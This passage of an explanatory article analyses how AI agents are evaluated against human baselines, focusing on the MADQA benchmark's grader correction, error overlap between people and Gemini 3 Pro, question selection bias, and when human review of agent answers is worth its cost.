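Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to AI graders, and the MADQA team follows this method.

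Suppose a grader accepts 80% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90:

true rate = (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.85 = 0.82

Out of 1,000 answers, about 824 are correct, and the grader accepts 782 of them. It also accepts 18 of the 176 wrong ones, for a total of 800. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the measured accuracy of 80% is only about two points too low.

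With MADQA's specificity of 1, the formula divides the observed score by 0.98. But the specificity is uncertain because it depends on how many of the 200 answers were wrong. If 60 were wrong and the grader rejected them all, the true specificity could still be as low as about 0.95. At that value, the corrected human score would be 81.3% instead of 82.2%.

The formula works poorly with a weak grader. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the denominator is 0.20, so a one-point error in the observed score becomes a five-point error in the result. The formula can also give impossible results. With MADQA's figures, any observed score above 98% would give a result above 100%.

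*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses another problem, which arises when researchers use the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, although the grader may treat their answers differently. MADQA reports one pair of figures for both people and agents, but people may make typing errors or use abbreviations that agents avoid. Suppose the grader accepts 96% of people's correct answers, 99% of an agent's, and no wrong answers from either. If both have an observed score of 80.6%, the true scores are 84.0% for people and 81.4% for the agent, but correcting both with a single sensitivity of 98% would show a tie. To rule this out, the MADQA team would have to measure the grader separately on human and agent answers.

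The correction applies only to the average, so it can't identify which marks are wrong. At a sensitivity of 0.98, the grader would fail to accept about eight of the roughly 411 correct answers people gave. Up to about eight of the 86 human errors could then be grader errors, and someone would have to read the answers to find them.

### How common faulty tasks are

Recent audits found many faults in agent benchmarks, but they chose the tasks to review in different ways:

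| Benchmark | What the audit covered | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 168 benchmarks of many kinds | 34,285 tasks, reviewed by an AI model | 25.7% of tasks |
| Five computer-use benchmarks | 150 attempts marked as failures | 15.3% of marks |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 programming tasks that an AI model often failed | 59.4% of tasks |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 programming tasks, with closer review of 286 that software flagged | About 30% of tasks |

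*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit. Its AI reviewer found major faults in 20.6% of agent tasks and 17.1% of retrieval tasks, the group closest to MADQA. People checked 56 of its major findings and fully confirmed 73%. If that rate held across all its findings, the overall share of faulty tasks would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. But the reviewer also missed 7 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of one benchmark of command-line tasks had fixed independently.

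The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It applies only to tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, not to the other 362. The 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the full benchmark is faulty. In one of them, the tests required a function called "get_annotation" that the instructions never mentioned. A working solution that used another name would fail, much like a correct answer that the key does not list.

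OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and made their own judgment before they could consult the software's analysis. They found 249 faulty tasks, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200.

In the computer-use audit, 16 of the 150 failure marks were grader errors and 7 came from broken tasks. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. The rate varied between benchmarks, from none of 24 failures in WorkArena, a test of office software, to 5 of 23 in WebArena. In one of the WebArena cases, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still marked as a failure.

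WebArena's human baseline could contain similar grading errors. If the students' 37 failures were wrongly marked at the same rate, 5 in 23, about eight more attempts would count as successes, and the human score would rise from 78% to 83%. The true number is probably lower, because Zhou and colleagues examined recordings of the failures and attributed them to the students' own mistakes. The rate itself is also uncertain, since with a sample of only 23, the actual rate for agents could be anywhere from 10% to 42%.

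## What equal accuracy shows and what it hides

People and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 82.2% on MADQA using the same keyword search. Equal scores can come from missing the same questions or different ones. Here the mistakes overlapped only a little, though more than chance would produce. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* concludes from the low overlap that people and the agent have "different competencies", but two equally able people who sometimes slip could show just as little overlap.

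### Which questions each got right

Only people answered 54 of the 500 questions correctly, and only Gemini 3 Pro answered another 53. People got 86 questions wrong in total, so both must have missed the 33 that Gemini did not answer correctly either. That leaves 360 questions that both got right:

| | Gemini right | Gemini wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 360 | 54 | 414 |
| People wrong | 53 | 33 | 86 |
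| Total | 413 | 87 | 500 |

The totals correspond to 82.8% for people and 82.6% for Gemini, slightly above 82.2%, because this count treats partly correct answers as fully right.

In the table, Gemini correctly answered 360 of the 414 questions that people got right (87%), which does not support the claim in the paper's summary that people and agents "succeed on largely different questions". Their failures overlapped much less, as Gemini missed only 33 of the 86 questions that people missed (38%).

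### How precise the tie is

The two had the same result on 393 questions, so only the other 107 can show which is better, and those split 54 to 53. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) gives a smaller example, comparing an AI search agent called READ with a BM25 system on 51 questions. Their results differed on 22, with 13 favouring READ and nine favouring BM25. A fair coin tossed 22 times would split at least that unevenly about half the time, so READ's lead of 7.8 points is weak evidence that it is better.

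The margin of error for such a paired comparison also depends mainly on the number of questions on which the two differ. If *b* and *c* are the two parts of the split and *n* is the number of questions, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For MADQA, this is 1.96 × √107 / 500, or 4.1 percentage points. On a very large set of similar questions, people could therefore be about four points better or worse than Gemini. A clear difference would have required the 107 questions to split about 65 to 42, a lead of 4.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 80.6%, is also too close to people for the test to show who is better.

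The paper reports both scores as 82.2 ± 2.0 and calls these figures confidence intervals, but it does not state the confidence level. The usual 95% margin for a single score of 82.2% on 500 questions is 1.96 × √(0.822 × 0.178 / 500), or 3.4 points. The paper's margin also includes uncertainty about the grader, so at 95% it should be wider than that. One standard error, which omits the factor of 1.96, is 1.7 points, so ±2.0 may be one standard error with an allowance for the grader. A reader who takes it for a 95% margin would be too confident about small differences between systems.

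### Agreement beyond chance

Two answerers who are each right about 83% of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, used earlier to compare reviewers, allows for this. The calculation for people and Gemini has three steps:

1. They had the same result on 393 of 500 questions, so the observed agreement is (360 + 33) / 500 = 0.786.
2. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.828 × 0.826 of the questions and both wrong on 0.172 × 0.174. The chance agreement is the sum, 0.714.
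3. Kappa is (0.786 − 0.714) / (1 − 0.714), or 0.25.

The paper reports 0.24. Two more disagreements would produce that figure, so a small difference in how the team counted could explain it.

With the two totals fixed, kappa depends only on how many failures people and Gemini share:

| Questions both missed | Questions only one got right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 173 | −0.21 |
| 15 | 143 | 0 |
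| 33 (actual) | 107 | 0.25 |
| 46 | 81 | 0.43 |
| 86 | 1 | 0.99 |

If people and Gemini made errors independently, they would share about 15 failures. They actually shared 33, more than twice as many. Pairs of AI models with similar accuracy had a kappa of about 0.43, which would mean about 46 shared failures for a pair as accurate as people and Gemini.

The difference between 0.25 and 0.43 is probably real, because the 95% range for people and Gemini is roughly 0.15 to 0.36, which excludes 0.43. The contrast is weaker for models from different developers, because the paper gives a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4 for GPT and Gemini models, which overlaps with that range. Some of the higher agreement between models may therefore come from pairs that share a developer, and probably much of their training.

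Kappa between people and the 17 agents ranged from 0.06 to 0.24, which the paper describes as low agreement "despite similar overall accuracy". But the agents' accuracy ranged from 19.5% to 82.2%, and a large difference in accuracy between people and an agent limits kappa. If an agent gets 20% of the questions right and people also get all of those right, kappa is still only 0.10. The low kappas for weak agents mostly reflect their low accuracy, so the comparison with Gemini is more informative.

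### Could two similar people produce the same table?

A low kappa does not have to mean that two answerers are good at different things. Suppose 25 of the 500 questions are too hard for anyone. Two equally able people answer the other 475, and each slips on 13% of them at random. The expected results are almost identical to the real ones:

| | People and Gemini | Two equally able people |
|---|---|---|
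| Both right | 360 | 360 |
| Only one right | 54 and 53 | 54 and 54 |
| Both wrong | 33 | 33 |

The two people in this example have the same abilities but would still have a kappa of 0.25. One person who took the test twice, having forgotten the questions, could produce similar results. Random slips could also explain why people agree less with Gemini than models agree with each other, as long as models' errors are more repeatable than people's.

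Some evidence points to a real difference between Gemini and people. Of the 54 questions that only Gemini missed, about 23 (43%) were retrieval failures, meaning it failed to cite a correct document. People had only 11 retrieval failures in the whole test. Random slips would not explain why Gemini had so many more.

Separating slips from differences in ability would require a second set of human answers and a second run of the agent. If two people agreed with each other no more than they agreed with Gemini, the low kappa would be little evidence of a difference between people and AI. If the kappa between two people were 0.5, people would share weaknesses that Gemini does not have. MADQA appears to have only one human answer per question, so its published results cannot show which is the case.

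### Research on shared errors

Researchers who compare human and machine vision call this kind of analysis error consistency. It measures whether a model and people miss the same items more often than their accuracy alone would produce. Kang and colleagues applied it to their image questions. They took the majority answer in each viewing condition, counted the questions that only the model or only the majority got right, and divided this count by the number expected if the model's errors were random. The result is roughly 1 minus kappa. For people and Gemini in MADQA, it would be 107 / 143, or 0.75.

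One of the models, SigLIP, processes the image and the text separately and then measures how well they match. It differed from people who glimpsed the image on about 370 of the 960 questions, compared with about 430 if its errors were random, a ratio of 0.87. Its results were closest to those of people who had only a glimpse. If its errors were random, its results should have been closer to those of people who had read the question first and had unlimited time, because those people were more accurate.

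Models that read the image and question together made errors that were, on average, more like those of people who could look for as long as they wanted. A model can therefore appear more or less human-like depending on how researchers tested the people. In MADQA, people with a time limit or without a PDF viewer might miss different questions and so have a different kappa with Gemini.

The image study also measured agreement between people. The average kappa between one person and the majority of the others was 0.37 after a glimpse and 0.63 when the person had read the question first and had unlimited time. Readers can compare a model with these figures. Kappa between two individuals would probably be lower, because a majority vote removes many random slips.

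People and models can make similar errors for different reasons, and Kang and colleagues draw no conclusions about shared mechanisms. Someone who glimpses an image may miss a detail because they had no time to look at it, while SigLIP may miss it because it reduces the image to a summary before using the text. A blurred image can also make a question hard for everyone.

Kappa also doesn't account for what the wrong answers were. On the 33 questions that both people and Gemini missed, they may have given the same wrong answer or two unrelated ones. If Gemini also named the Certifying Scientist instead of the Forensic Scientist, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the fact that both answers were marked wrong, unless the answer key was wrong.

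### What the total hides about question types

Equal totals can also hide different strengths on different kinds of question. The MADQA paper gives separate scores for questions that need several pages. It does not give the number of these questions in the test, but the published percentages fit 84 with several pages in one document and 51 with pages in different documents. The scores on the other 365 follow from the totals:

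| Questions | Number | People | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page | 365 | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Several pages in one document | 84 | 79.6% | 66.8% |
| Several documents | 51 | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| All | 500 | 82.2% | 82.2% |

People earned 10.5 more points than Gemini on the 84 questions that need several pages in one document, counting half credit for partly correct answers. Gemini made up the difference by earning 10 more points than people on the one-page questions and half a point more on those that need several documents.

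People may lead because they have a PDF viewer, which the agent lacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 66.8% on these questions, although it beat people by 10 points on questions that need several documents. With only 84 questions, a lead of 12.8 points is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. The smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

For a company whose questions are mostly about single long reports, the 12.8-point gap may matter more than the tie. But the gap could disappear if the agent had a tool for turning pages, so it doesn't show that people are better at combining information.

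### Choosing between two answers

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* suggests that people and agents working together could be more accurate than either alone. If someone always picked the right answer when either had found it, they would get 360 + 54 + 53 = 467 questions right, or 93.4%, and miss only the 33 that both had missed.

This perfect chooser would have to know which answer is correct, and anyone who always knew that would not need the other two. A real chooser would settle only some of the 107 disagreements correctly:

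| Disagreements settled correctly | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 82.7% |
| 70% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 91.3% |
| 100% | 93.4% |

The chooser also cannot tell which disagreements include a correct answer. If people and Gemini gave different wrong answers to all 33 questions they both missed, there would be 140 conflicts, and in almost a quarter of them neither answer would be correct. Some pairs of correct answers would also look like conflicts, because people and Gemini may word them differently. When both give the same wrong answer, the chooser sees no disagreement that could reveal the error.

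The 93.4% also does not show that people and AI make an especially good pair, because the two equally able people in the earlier example would reach the same figure. Each would be right on many of the questions the other got wrong. Two models with the same accuracy and a kappa of 0.43 would reach about 91%. A fair test would therefore compare a person working with an agent against two people and against two agents, with every pair using the same method to choose between answers.

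### How the choice of questions tilts the comparison

MADQA reserved 100 of the 500 places in its test set for questions that nearly all models had missed, and chose the rest to separate strong models from weak ones. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the 16 models whose answers determined the selection.

Reserving part of a test for questions that models miss lowers the models' scores compared with people's. Suppose people and a model each answer 80% of a large set of questions correctly, and their errors are independent. On a test made of 100 questions that the model missed and 400 random ones, people would still score 80%, but the model would score 64% if it repeated its earlier answers. The effect in MADQA is probably much smaller, because its question selection depended on 16 models, not just Gemini, and questions that are hard for models are often hard for people too.

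The way the team chose the other 400 questions may have favoured Gemini. Among questions of similar difficulty, the team preferred those that models with high overall scores got right and models with low scores got wrong. If the eight best of the 16 models are the ones that answer a question correctly, Gemini must be among them, because it ranked first, whereas a random group of eight has only a 50% chance of including it. Preferring questions that the best models get right therefore raises those models' scores, but has no such direct effect on people's scores.

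The selection also changed the mix of questions. About 27% of the test questions need several pages, compared with 17.3% of the full benchmark. Reweighting the scores in the table of question types to match the original mix would give people 82.8% and Gemini 84.1%. This adjusts only for the number of pages needed, and the difference is within the margin of error. A better check would have people and Gemini answer a random sample of all 2,250 questions.

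### Were 100 questions really unsolved?

The main text of the MADQA paper describes the 100 reserved questions as ones that "no current model can solve", but Gemini must have answered at least 13 of them correctly, because it was right on 413 of the 500 questions and only 400 were not reserved. It probably answered more than 13 correctly, since it is unlikely to have been right on all of the other 400.

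The definition explains part of this, because it allowed the group to include questions that one of the 16 models had answered correctly, and that model could have been Gemini.

The scoring method probably matters more. The team selected questions using its original, strict text-matching measure, but 35% of the answers that got no credit under that measure were correct. If the same share applied to the 100 questions, Gemini would have been right on about 35 of them, more than enough to explain a score above 80%. Gemini averaged 68.8% on the full benchmark under the strict measure, but 82.2% on the harder test set under the AI grader.

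A later count by the MADQA team supports this explanation. With the AI grader, only 42 of the test questions (8.4%) were answered correctly by fewer than 10% of the agents, so at least 58 of the 100 reserved questions were easier than they had seemed. The wording in the answer key may have been something no model matched exactly, in which case the strict measure marked every model wrong.

The measure may not be the only cause. A model that fails a question once may succeed on another try, and the team extended some of the accepted answers after people took the test. The team could separate these causes by scoring the original 16 models' answers to the 100 questions with the AI grader. Until then, the name "unsolved" is misleading, and a score above 80% is not enough to show that a model has made a breakthrough.

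### Answers that models remember

An agent can also get a MADQA question right from memory. Of GPT-5's 75 correct answers in the test without documents, 41 were facts, such as the name of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction in 2014. The other 34 were answers to yes-or-no or two-option questions, which a person could also guess.

The six models in that test scored 9–15%. Gemini 3 Pro was not among them, and the closest model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which guessed 13.1% of the answers correctly. Memory would have added fewer than 13 points to its score as an agent, because it would have found many of the same answers in the documents. If an agent knows 13% of the answers and would otherwise miss a fifth of those, its memory adds 2.6 points. The gain would be larger if the facts it remembered were hard to find.

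The paper instead subtracts the guessed share from a model's score and calls the remaining 70 or more points "genuine comprehension". This treats every answer the model could guess as one it did not find in the documents, so it probably understates how much the model got from reading.

Memory can also help an agent find a page. If the agent already suspects that the inspector general was John Sopko, it can search for "Sopko", a rare word that BM25 weights heavily. It may then cite the correct page, and a reader could not tell from the citations that it had used outside knowledge.

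Researchers could rescore people and Gemini after removing the questions that Gemini answers correctly without documents. If Gemini then scored clearly below people, memory would probably explain part of the tie. Gemini should try each question several times without documents, because a single correct answer to a yes-or-no question may be luck.

### MADQA scores since the comparison

The tie is between people and the best agent available when Snowflake announced the benchmark in March 2026. At ICML in July, Borchmann and colleagues still presented 82.2% as the highest agent score. On 7 August, a product from the software company Progress took first place on the public leaderboard, according to an article on the company's own website, *How Progress Agentic RAG Reached #1 on the Snowflake MADQA Leaderboard* (Navarro, 2026). "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software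 finds relevant text and gives it to a model to write an answer.

The announcement gives the rank but no score. If the leaderboard uses the same accuracy measure and still lists the Gemini agent, the new system must have scored more than 82.2%, though the margin is unknown.

Navarro describes a system that combines several kinds of search and maps the connections between people, places and other things in the documents. Even if this system had a large lead over people, researchers would have to give people the same search tools and test them again to compare the two fairly.

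## Deciding whether an agent is good enough

A person working alone on MADQA gets roughly one answer in six wrong. An organisation needs more than that figure to decide whether to use an agent with a similar score, because the organisation's current process may be better or worse than one person with a search tool, and the agent's mistakes may do more or less harm than a person's.

### Which people to compare it with

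The most useful comparison is usually with the process the agent would replace. If one clerk looks things up and nobody checks the answers, the agent has to match that clerk. If a specialist does the work, or two people check each other, it has to match the specialist or the pair.

Whether an agent is good enough can depend on which human baseline it is compared with. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the person being sued had not responded. Court staff spend about four minutes per case checking the paperwork before the court rules for the creditor. The court granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects serious enough that it should have refused them. Law students with a checklist and up to ten minutes per case rejected 8 of 11 cases with such defects. A tool that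 caught half of these defects would therefore do much better than the court but worse than the students.

Expertise matters most when a task needs specialist knowledge. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to people recruited online, who got 38.3% right. GPT-5-mini got 68.2%, and the experts who tried GPQA in 2023 scored 65%. The experts and the online recruits answered different selections of questions, so the comparison is loose, but the model clearly does far better than ordinary people and may be no better than a specialist.

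Experts can also disagree about what counts as an error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field judged whether each of 40 data analyses had a major flaw. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.30 out of a possible 1. For work like this, an agent that matches one expert might fail another's review, so it should be compared with several experts.

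### What three people can do together

An organisation can also have several people answer the same question and take the majority answer. If three people are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.551 + 0.363 = 0.914

The group is right 91% of the time, so an agent that scores 85% would beat each of the three people but lose to their vote. The advantage shrinks if the same questions are hard for everyone. Here half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and each person still averages 82%:

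| Questions | One person | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 95% | 99% |
| Hard half | 69% | 77% |
| All | 82% | 88% |

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of voting with three people per question. The middle column below gives the score that the formula predicts for independent errors:

| Test | One person | Predicted vote | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 79.8% | 89.4% | 81.7% |
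| FACTS Search (questions that need a web search) | 58.5% | 62.6% | 69.4% |
| SHADE-Arena (spotting sabotage by an AI agent) | 43.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |

On SimpleQA Verified, voting added two points instead of the predicted ten, which suggests that people mostly missed the same questions. Participants could use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely, so a chatbot could have given several people the same wrong answer.

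Voting did better than predicted on FACTS Search. People typed their own answers, so those who were wrong may have disagreed with each other, leaving a three-way tie that a tie-break could have settled correctly. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since the test had only 180 questions. SHADE-Arena shows that voting can lower accuracy, because when most people are wrong about a yes-or-no question, a vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

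Three people also take three times as long as one. At MADQA's average speed, that is about ten minutes of work per question.

### Weighing errors by cost

A benchmark normally counts every wrong answer the same, but an organisation has to pay for the consequences. In this invented example, the agent makes fewer errors than the person, but each one costs more:

| | Error rate | Cost per error | Cost of errors per 100 questions |
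|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 18% | 20 | 360 |
| Agent | 10% | 50 | 500 |

The agent would have to cut its error rate below 7.2%, or the average cost of its errors below 36, to do better than the person. An agent's errors could cost more if they are harder to notice. A person who couldn't find a figure might leave a gap that a colleague fills the same day, whereas an agent might supply a plausible figure from the wrong year's report, which could go straight into a budget. An agent's errors can also cost less. In MADQA, blank answers made up a larger share of the agents' failures than of people's, and a blank usually does less damage than a wrong figure.

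The calculation should also include the cost of the work itself. If the person's time costs 200 per 100 questions and running the agent costs 20, the totals are 560 for the person and 520 for the agent, so the agent is cheaper overall despite its costlier errors.

The Los Angeles cases show that real errors can differ greatly in seriousness. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 judgments that the court had granted. In 4% of them, a defect should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded less money, and in 32%, the creditor should have corrected its paperwork first. A missed correction may lead to another filing, but a judgment that should never have been granted can cost someone part of their wages. Overall accuracy would not reveal that a tool caught the paperwork errors but missed the rest.

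The harm done by each kind of error also affects how a group should vote. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly approve 20% of bad cases and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, independently. If two votes are enough for approval, the group approves 10.4% of the bad cases and rejects 2.8% of the good ones. If approval must be unanimous, it approves only 0.8% of the bad cases but rejects 27.1% of the good ones. Unanimity makes sense if a wrong approval is much more harmful than a wrong rejection. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which used votes from 28 language models on four tasks, reports that the best rule can change when the voters tend to make the same errors.

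### Every copy makes the same mistake

If one clerk misunderstands a form, another may still read it correctly, but every copy of an agent will probably make the same mistake. Suppose an office handles 10,000 forms, and 500 of them have an unusual layout. An agent that always misreads this layout gets those 500 wrong. Clerks who misread a random 5% of all forms also get about 500 wrong.

The error rates are equal, but a second clerk would correctly handle about 475 of the 500 cases the first clerk got wrong, while a second copy of the agent would repeat all 500 of its errors. The agent's errors would also all affect customers who use that layout. However, once someone notices the problem, one change to the agent's instructions might fix every copy.

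*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI models in a mathematics competition, gives a formula for how much repeated attempts are worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. In the study, giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy to make the errors less alike did not solve the problem.

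Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models made predictions about stocks, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. Their three votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone. The expected accuracy with independent errors was 64.9%.

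*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem with 15 models. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Part of this gap may come from weaker models outvoting stronger ones, but the models that missed a question also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A second model from the same developer is therefore a weak check on the first.

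People's slips probably vary more than this, since one person's attention may lapse where another's doesn't. But people can still share a misunderstanding, for example if they all learned the job from the same faulty manual.

### Is human performance a fair standard?

The argument for a human baseline is that an agent should not have to be perfect when the people it would replace are not. If staff get 18% of answers wrong, an agent gets 10% wrong, and their errors are equally serious, rejecting the agent for its mistakes leaves the organisation with more errors. The Los Angeles court's record supports this, because the realistic alternative to an imperfect tool was a four-minute check that let serious defects through.

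Human judgement is also an imperfect measure of an agent's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and human auditors agreed on 86%. A third check of the disagreements found that both the agent and the human auditors had made errors.

The average performance of one unaided person is a low bar wherever people already check each other's work. If the first person gets 18% wrong and a colleague catches half of those errors, the organisation's error rate is 9%. An agent that gets 15% wrong would beat the human baseline but make the results worse if it replaced both people. It might be a good replacement for the first person alone, provided the colleague caught the agent's errors as often. A benchmark score can't show whether the colleague would, which is one reason Burnell and colleagues say organisations also need to test a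 system in the work it will actually do.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that testing AI alone against people alone encourages developers to build systems that replace people, and that researchers should instead measure how much AI improves people's performance. They would keep solo tests as a cheap first screen and save tests with real participants mainly for systems close to release. Between those stages, AI models could simulate the human user, though they warn that simulated users probably show too little fatigue and bias. That would be a serious flaw in a test of whether tired people catch an agent's errors.

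A human baseline is a reasonable minimum score for an agent that would replace one person whose work nobody checks. It is too low for an agent that would replace a process that includes a check, and it doesn't show how well a person and an agent would work together.

### How well people and agents check each other

People and Gemini 3 Pro often failed on different MADQA questions. Someone who always chose the right answer between them would have scored 93.4%, but real reviewers have to find the errors before they can choose.

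In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) recorded every message between one scientist and a team of AI agents during three experiments. The agents ran the X-ray equipment, analysed the measurements and chose where to measure next. The scientist's errors were mostly slips, misread status reports and inaccurate estimates. For example, the scientist once gave the wrong data folder and another time gave a value that was off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught both errors.

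The scientist caught a different kind of error, often by looking at plots of the results. In one case, an agent had confirmed a setting that allowed steps as small as 0.01 mm between measurements, but the scientist saw that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent then found and corrected the fault in the code. At least two participants, human or AI, took part in 59–68% of all corrections. These figures come from a single scientist and don't include errors that nobody noticed.

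Worledge and colleagues ran a larger test with 66 law students. Some reviewed court files alone, and others had an AI tool that judged each legal requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. The tool raised students' average accuracy from about 88% to 94% and cut their time per requirement by 26%. Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a case that students without it had judged correctly.

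The tool alone averaged about 93%, and adding a student raised that by roughly one point, which could be chance. On one requirement that involved comparing the amounts in two documents, the tool was right 93% of the time alone and 91% with a student.

Reviewers did worse when they had to follow an agent's work across many websites. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge a web agent's finished answers. The employees recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary with citations, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable.

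In a follow-up with 12 other people, an improved version of the list raised the number of correct judgements only from 35 to 37 out of 48. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the improved list, compared with 3.6 without it. A clearer display can therefore make people trust a poor check more.

Seeing an agent's answer can also bias people towards it. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise may be due to chance. In a separate test, software chose between the human and AI answers by comparing how confident each was. This raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to only 69.3%, although people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of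 all questions. The participants were not experts, and their majority vote was 19 points less accurate than the model, so a specialist might add more.

Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of ratings four points off but only 29% of those two points off.

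### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile if the errors it prevents would waste more time than the check takes. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check takes 27 minutes and an error that gets through wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every draft is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of them contain an error (27 / 600).

The same calculation works for a MADQA agent that gets 18% of its answers wrong. Searching again takes a person 3.3 minutes on average, so a check that caught every error would save time overall if each error caused more than about 18 minutes of extra work (3.3 / 0.18). If the reviewer caught only 44% of the errors, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, the threshold would rise to about 42 minutes.

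Reviewers may check too little if they trust the agent too much. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with an AI reviewer that could make up to nine lookups per draft. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts contained errors, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups than when they told it the true figure of 30%. The experiment did not include people, but a person who has just approved 50 correct answers in a row might become careless in a similar way.

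*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people checked AI output more closely when checking took less effort or when they were more aware of the consequences of an error. It also points out that reviewers' capacity doesn't grow with the amount of work agents produce. An organisation may therefore want people to check only the answers that software flags as doubtful.

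*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows the weakness of this plan in a simulation of errors in US food aid payments. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases met the target in just 21 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary human review raised that to 27, because people could also find errors in cases the AI had not flagged. Someone should therefore also check a random sample of the unflagged cases, without first seeing the agent's answers. Together with the checks on flagged cases, this sample would let the organisation estimate the agent's error rate on its own documents, which may differ from its benchmark error rate.
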